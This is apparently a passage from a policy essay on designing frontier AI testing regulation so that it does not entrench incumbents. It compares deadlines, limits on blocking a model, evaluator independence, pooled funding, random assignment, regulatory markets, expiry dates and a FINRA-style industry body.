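A decision deadline, like the one in the American AI Security Act, limits how long an entrant waits. But if a missed deadline lets the developer release its model, a staff shortage becomes a safety problem. If six developers submit models in the same two months and the agency can review only four properly, it must rush its reviews or let two models through unexamined. Blocking each model until the agency answers protects the public better but makes the entrant's wait depend on the agency's workload.

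Developers could also exploit a deadline by answering questions slowly. The law could pause the deadline while the agency waits for an answer, but the agency could then prolong the review by asking more questions.

Another safeguard limits the grounds for blocking a model. As one option, the June framework from Anthropic would let an agency act only in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
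- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

Because the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk, it would find it harder to refuse a newcomer's model on a hunch or as a political favour to a rival. But it would have to allow the release if the evaluator missed a danger that the agency's own experts had noticed. The third ground could also hurt a newcomer if good evaluators were too busy to spend enough time on its model.

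The same framework would hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards. This would rule out the shortcut that *Certified Safe* predicted for established firms. Regulators would also have to ignore a developer's record of careful work, even though that record is some evidence about its next model. They would still have to decide which models are equivalent. DeepSeek and CAISI, for example, would probably compare V4 Pro with different American models, because they disagreed about how far it trails the leaders.

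Anthropic also suggests fast court review. Either the agency would have to sue before imposing any remedy, or a developer could challenge a remedy afterwards through an expedited process. The first option is better for an entrant, because the government has to bring the case and the model normally stays on sale in the meantime. For an imminent danger, a temporary order could take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The drawback is that judges with little technical training would decide some urgent safety questions.

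Limits in a testing law, such as deadlines and appeals, don't help if officials can go around them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the government's interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 as improvised regulation. The limits in a testing law would not have applied to those interventions. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the testing law the only way to block a model over the dangers the law covers, and it might not want to give up its other options in an emergency.

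### Keeping incumbents from writing the tests

California has started to open up standard-setting. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026). A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and must convene working groups in which outsiders help identify the standards, according to CalMatters. The agency has until January 2028 to set this up. The scheme is voluntary, and the verifiers must stay independent of the companies they assess, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own independence standards, CIO Dive reported.

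Organisations that hope to certify AI models also have an interest in the rules. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have shielded certified models from some injury and damage claims, and the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted. Open meetings also favour organisations that can afford to send someone to every one. A newcomer with 30 employees may send nobody, so the agency might need to pay small developers to take part. It should also keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

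Conflict-of-interest rules apply to the people who run the tests. Anthropic proposes that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer and certify their independence, which could include disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment. It suggests they might also have to wait before taking a job at a company they had evaluated. Mehta would apply a similar cooling-off period to government officials and make them disclose private meetings with companies. Strict rules would shrink an already small pool of experts, since many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one.

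Pooled funding removes the evaluator's reason to please a particular customer, and it can also reduce a newcomer's bill. If evaluators need $25 million a year to examine five developers, and the developers split this equally, each pays $5 million. If they instead pay in proportion to revenue, an entrant with 1 percent of the group's combined revenue pays $250,000. The incumbents would then provide most of the money and might expect influence over how the fund spends it, so someone other than them has to run it.

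Anthropic also worries about "evaluator shopping", where a company seeks out the least demanding evaluator. It proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and assign the highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. If one of five evaluators is lenient, a company that could otherwise choose it would have only a one-in-five chance of getting it under random assignment.

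Economists tested a similar combination on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. When auditors were assigned to factories at random and received fixed pay from a central fund, and inspectors rechecked some of their readings, they reported pollution more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Like AI testers hired by developers, the auditors had been tempted to please the companies that hired them, though measuring smoke is much easier than measuring whether a model could help with a biological attack.

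Anthropic is an incumbent, but the random assignment and pooled funding it proposed would reduce its control over its own evaluators, so they hardly look like a way to hold back rivals. A better reason for suspicion is that its framework only suggests these two measures, and its October draft bill let companies pay their own evaluators.

### Competing evaluators

If there are only a few qualified evaluators, newcomers may have to wait behind companies that the evaluators consider more important. "Regulatory markets," which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (later a co-founder of Anthropic) proposed in 2019, are meant to increase the supply of evaluators. The government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, every AI company has to hire one, and the regulators compete for the work. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers and California's voluntary scheme are similar.

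Competition could produce lenient regulators instead of good ones. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model to study how the government should pay regulators to prevent this. Being careful costs a regulator 1 unit more than being careless, but a careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while a careless one never does. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have. The important case is a company that behaves safely only under a careful regulator.

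Under "bounty incentives", the government pays the regulator only for catching an unsafe company. Under "vigilant incentives", it always pays, but takes the money back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator's profit from such a company is:

| Payment rule | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1, because the company behaves and there is nobody to catch | 0 |
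| Vigilant | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 | 0, because the government takes the payment back |

The bounty therefore rewards carelessness, and companies soon go back to being unsafe. The vigilant payment makes care worthwhile if it exceeds the extra cost of care. Bova and colleagues add that a reputation system can work like a bounty if it gives the best ratings to regulators who catch the most companies. Anthropic's suggestion to rate evaluators on the quality of their reasoning should avoid that problem.

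In the model, a government regulator with the same detection rate deterred more unsafe behaviour than the regulatory market did, but it also slowed companies down in cases where society would prefer speed. The model treats all AI companies alike, so it can't show whether such a market helps entrants against incumbents. Its simulations also use 50 regulators, far more than frontier AI is likely to have soon.

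Bova and colleagues warn that companies might secretly reward regulators for approving their systems, a possibility their model leaves out. By the numbers above, a careful regulator makes only 0.2 units, so a company could tempt it into carelessness for slightly more than that, while winning the market is worth 100 units per period in the simulations. A larger government payment would raise the price of a bribe, but in the model it also leads to more over-regulation. The government needs its own experts in any case, because it can't take money back from a regulator for missing a danger if it never learns of that danger.

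Large evaluators might also buy up small ones and recreate the bottleneck. Bova and colleagues think governments should help new evaluators enter the market. Random assignment partly conflicts with this, since evaluators can't compete for customers if the government decides who gets which customer. They could instead compete for good ratings and a larger share of the assignments.

### Reviews and expiry dates

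A yearly review, which California will begin in 2027 and Anthropic also wants, can keep a threshold from covering small firms as computing gets cheaper. But frequent changes make planning harder for a company whose next training run is two years away, so a review works better if changes apply only to models that developers haven't started training.

An expiry date is a stronger check because the law ends unless legislators renew it. Mehta proposes one mainly to guard against abuse by the government, since an agency with power over AI companies would need its mandate renewed. The danger is that a useful law lapses because Congress is deadlocked. If a good law comes up for renewal every five years and has an 80 percent chance each time, it has a 51 percent chance of surviving three renewals. A harmful law with a 50 percent chance each time would have a 12.5 percent chance. An expiry date does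 more good when legislators can tell good laws from harmful ones. Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the law.

Requiring a study of how the law affects entry could help legislators make that decision. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a study that found the EU's privacy law led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to leave. Researchers could measure that because the store had so many apps. Frontier AI has too few companies for a similar count, so the law would have to make developers report figures such as compliance spending and release delays. Collecting these figures would be cheap, and a report due a year before the law expired would reach legislators in time. Officials would need to keep the figures confidential because publishing them could reveal a small company's finances to its rivals.

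### An agency, a market or an industry body

Demis Hassabis proposed a third kind of institution in July 2026, an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Developers would at first voluntarily share models with the body up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that the body would create the benchmarks for measuring risk. Three days later, news emerged that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same template, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

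The heads of several large companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, welcomed the proposal, according to Fortune (2026). But Ramzanali and Lenhart write that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

The proposal did not say who would control the body. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) would give independent members a majority on the board, as at FINRA, where they have 12 seats and the industry has 10. Developers would elect the industry members instead of getting a seat each. The government supervisor would set the coverage threshold, because incumbents would otherwise set it to suit themselves. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass it on to their customers. At a hypothetical rate of 0.5 percent, an entrant that buys $100 million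 of computing power would pay up to $500,000, and an incumbent that buys $10 billion would pay up to $50 million.

This design would remove only some of the incumbents' advantages. A majority of the industry members would have to approve each new independent member, so the industry could reject candidates it disliked. If incumbents had more votes than entrants, they could also win every industry seat unless the voting rules protected minorities. A developer that disputed a decision would have to appeal to the board and then to the supervisor before it could go to court. If each appeal took four weeks, an entrant spending $5 million a week would spend $40 million during the two appeals.

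Thomas also suggests starting with a voluntary body, whose founders would gain a "first-mover advantage in setting norms". He offers this as a reason for companies to join, but such an advantage is also a form of entrenchment. The American Conservative's complaint about a cartel applies more strongly to this kind of body than to a law that only requires tests because, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*, the body that Hassabis proposed could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

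The table compares the three institutions on the problems discussed above.

| Problem | Public agency | Licensed private evaluators | Industry-run body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Taxpayers can pay for tests | Developers pay unless there is a pool | Members or a levy pay |
| Delay and refusal | One queue, with direct access to the courts | Shorter queues if enough evaluators compete | One queue, with more appeals before court |
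| Who writes the tests | Officials, who depend on industry for expertise | Evaluators, under government targets | Staff of the body, under a board with industry members |
| Bottleneck | Hard to hire enough experts | Depends on new evaluators entering | Can pay enough to hire experts |
| Outdated rules | Changes slowly | Evaluators can update methods quickly | Can change quickly, but members may like rules that burden rivals |

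A public agency's main weakness is staffing. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much. He also notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, which would worry an entrant whose rivals had better political connections. Private evaluators avoid the pay limits but could repeat the credit-rating agencies' mistakes. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, which has long used independent standards to test how products fail.

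FINRA's record is disputed. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, as finding "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with government supervision. They want Congress to create a new expert agency that would also promote competition.

An entrant would probably do best if a public agency set the standards and several licensed evaluators ran the tests, paid from a common pool and sometimes assigned at random. Mehta sees no conflict between a public coordinator and competing private regulators, since the regulators could send their reports to the coordinator. This combination needs more legislation than an industry body that could start voluntarily, which partly explains why the industry's version has moved faster.

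### Matching safeguards to the critics' premises

The critics' argument had four premises: (1) testing imposes a large fixed cost, (2) the cost falls on challengers, (3) those challengers would otherwise enter the market, and (4) no redesign solves the problem. Any safeguard that works weakens premise 4, so the table lists that premise only for expiry dates, which let legislators replace a bad design. "Never tried" means that no government is known to have applied the safeguard to frontier AI.

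| Safeguard | Premise it weakens | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that rise with size | 2 | In force in California |
| Automatability trigger | 1 | Never tried |
| Decision deadline | 1, by limiting delay | Never tried; in the American AI Security Act bill |
| Limited grounds for blocking | 1, by reducing legal risk | Never tried |
| Equal standards for equal capability | 2 | Never tried |
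| Fast court review | 1, by reducing delay and legal risk | Never tried |
| Open standard-setting | 2 | California law passed, standards still to come |
| Conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators | 2 | California laws passed, no results yet |
| Pooled funding | 1 and 2 | Never tried |
| Random assignment of evaluators | 2 | Never tried |
| Competing licensed evaluators | 1, by lowering prices and waiting times | Voluntary scheme passed in California, not yet running |
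| Yearly threshold review | 2 | Starts in California in 2027 |
| Expiry date | 4 | Never tried |
| Required study of entry | Tests 3 | Never tried |
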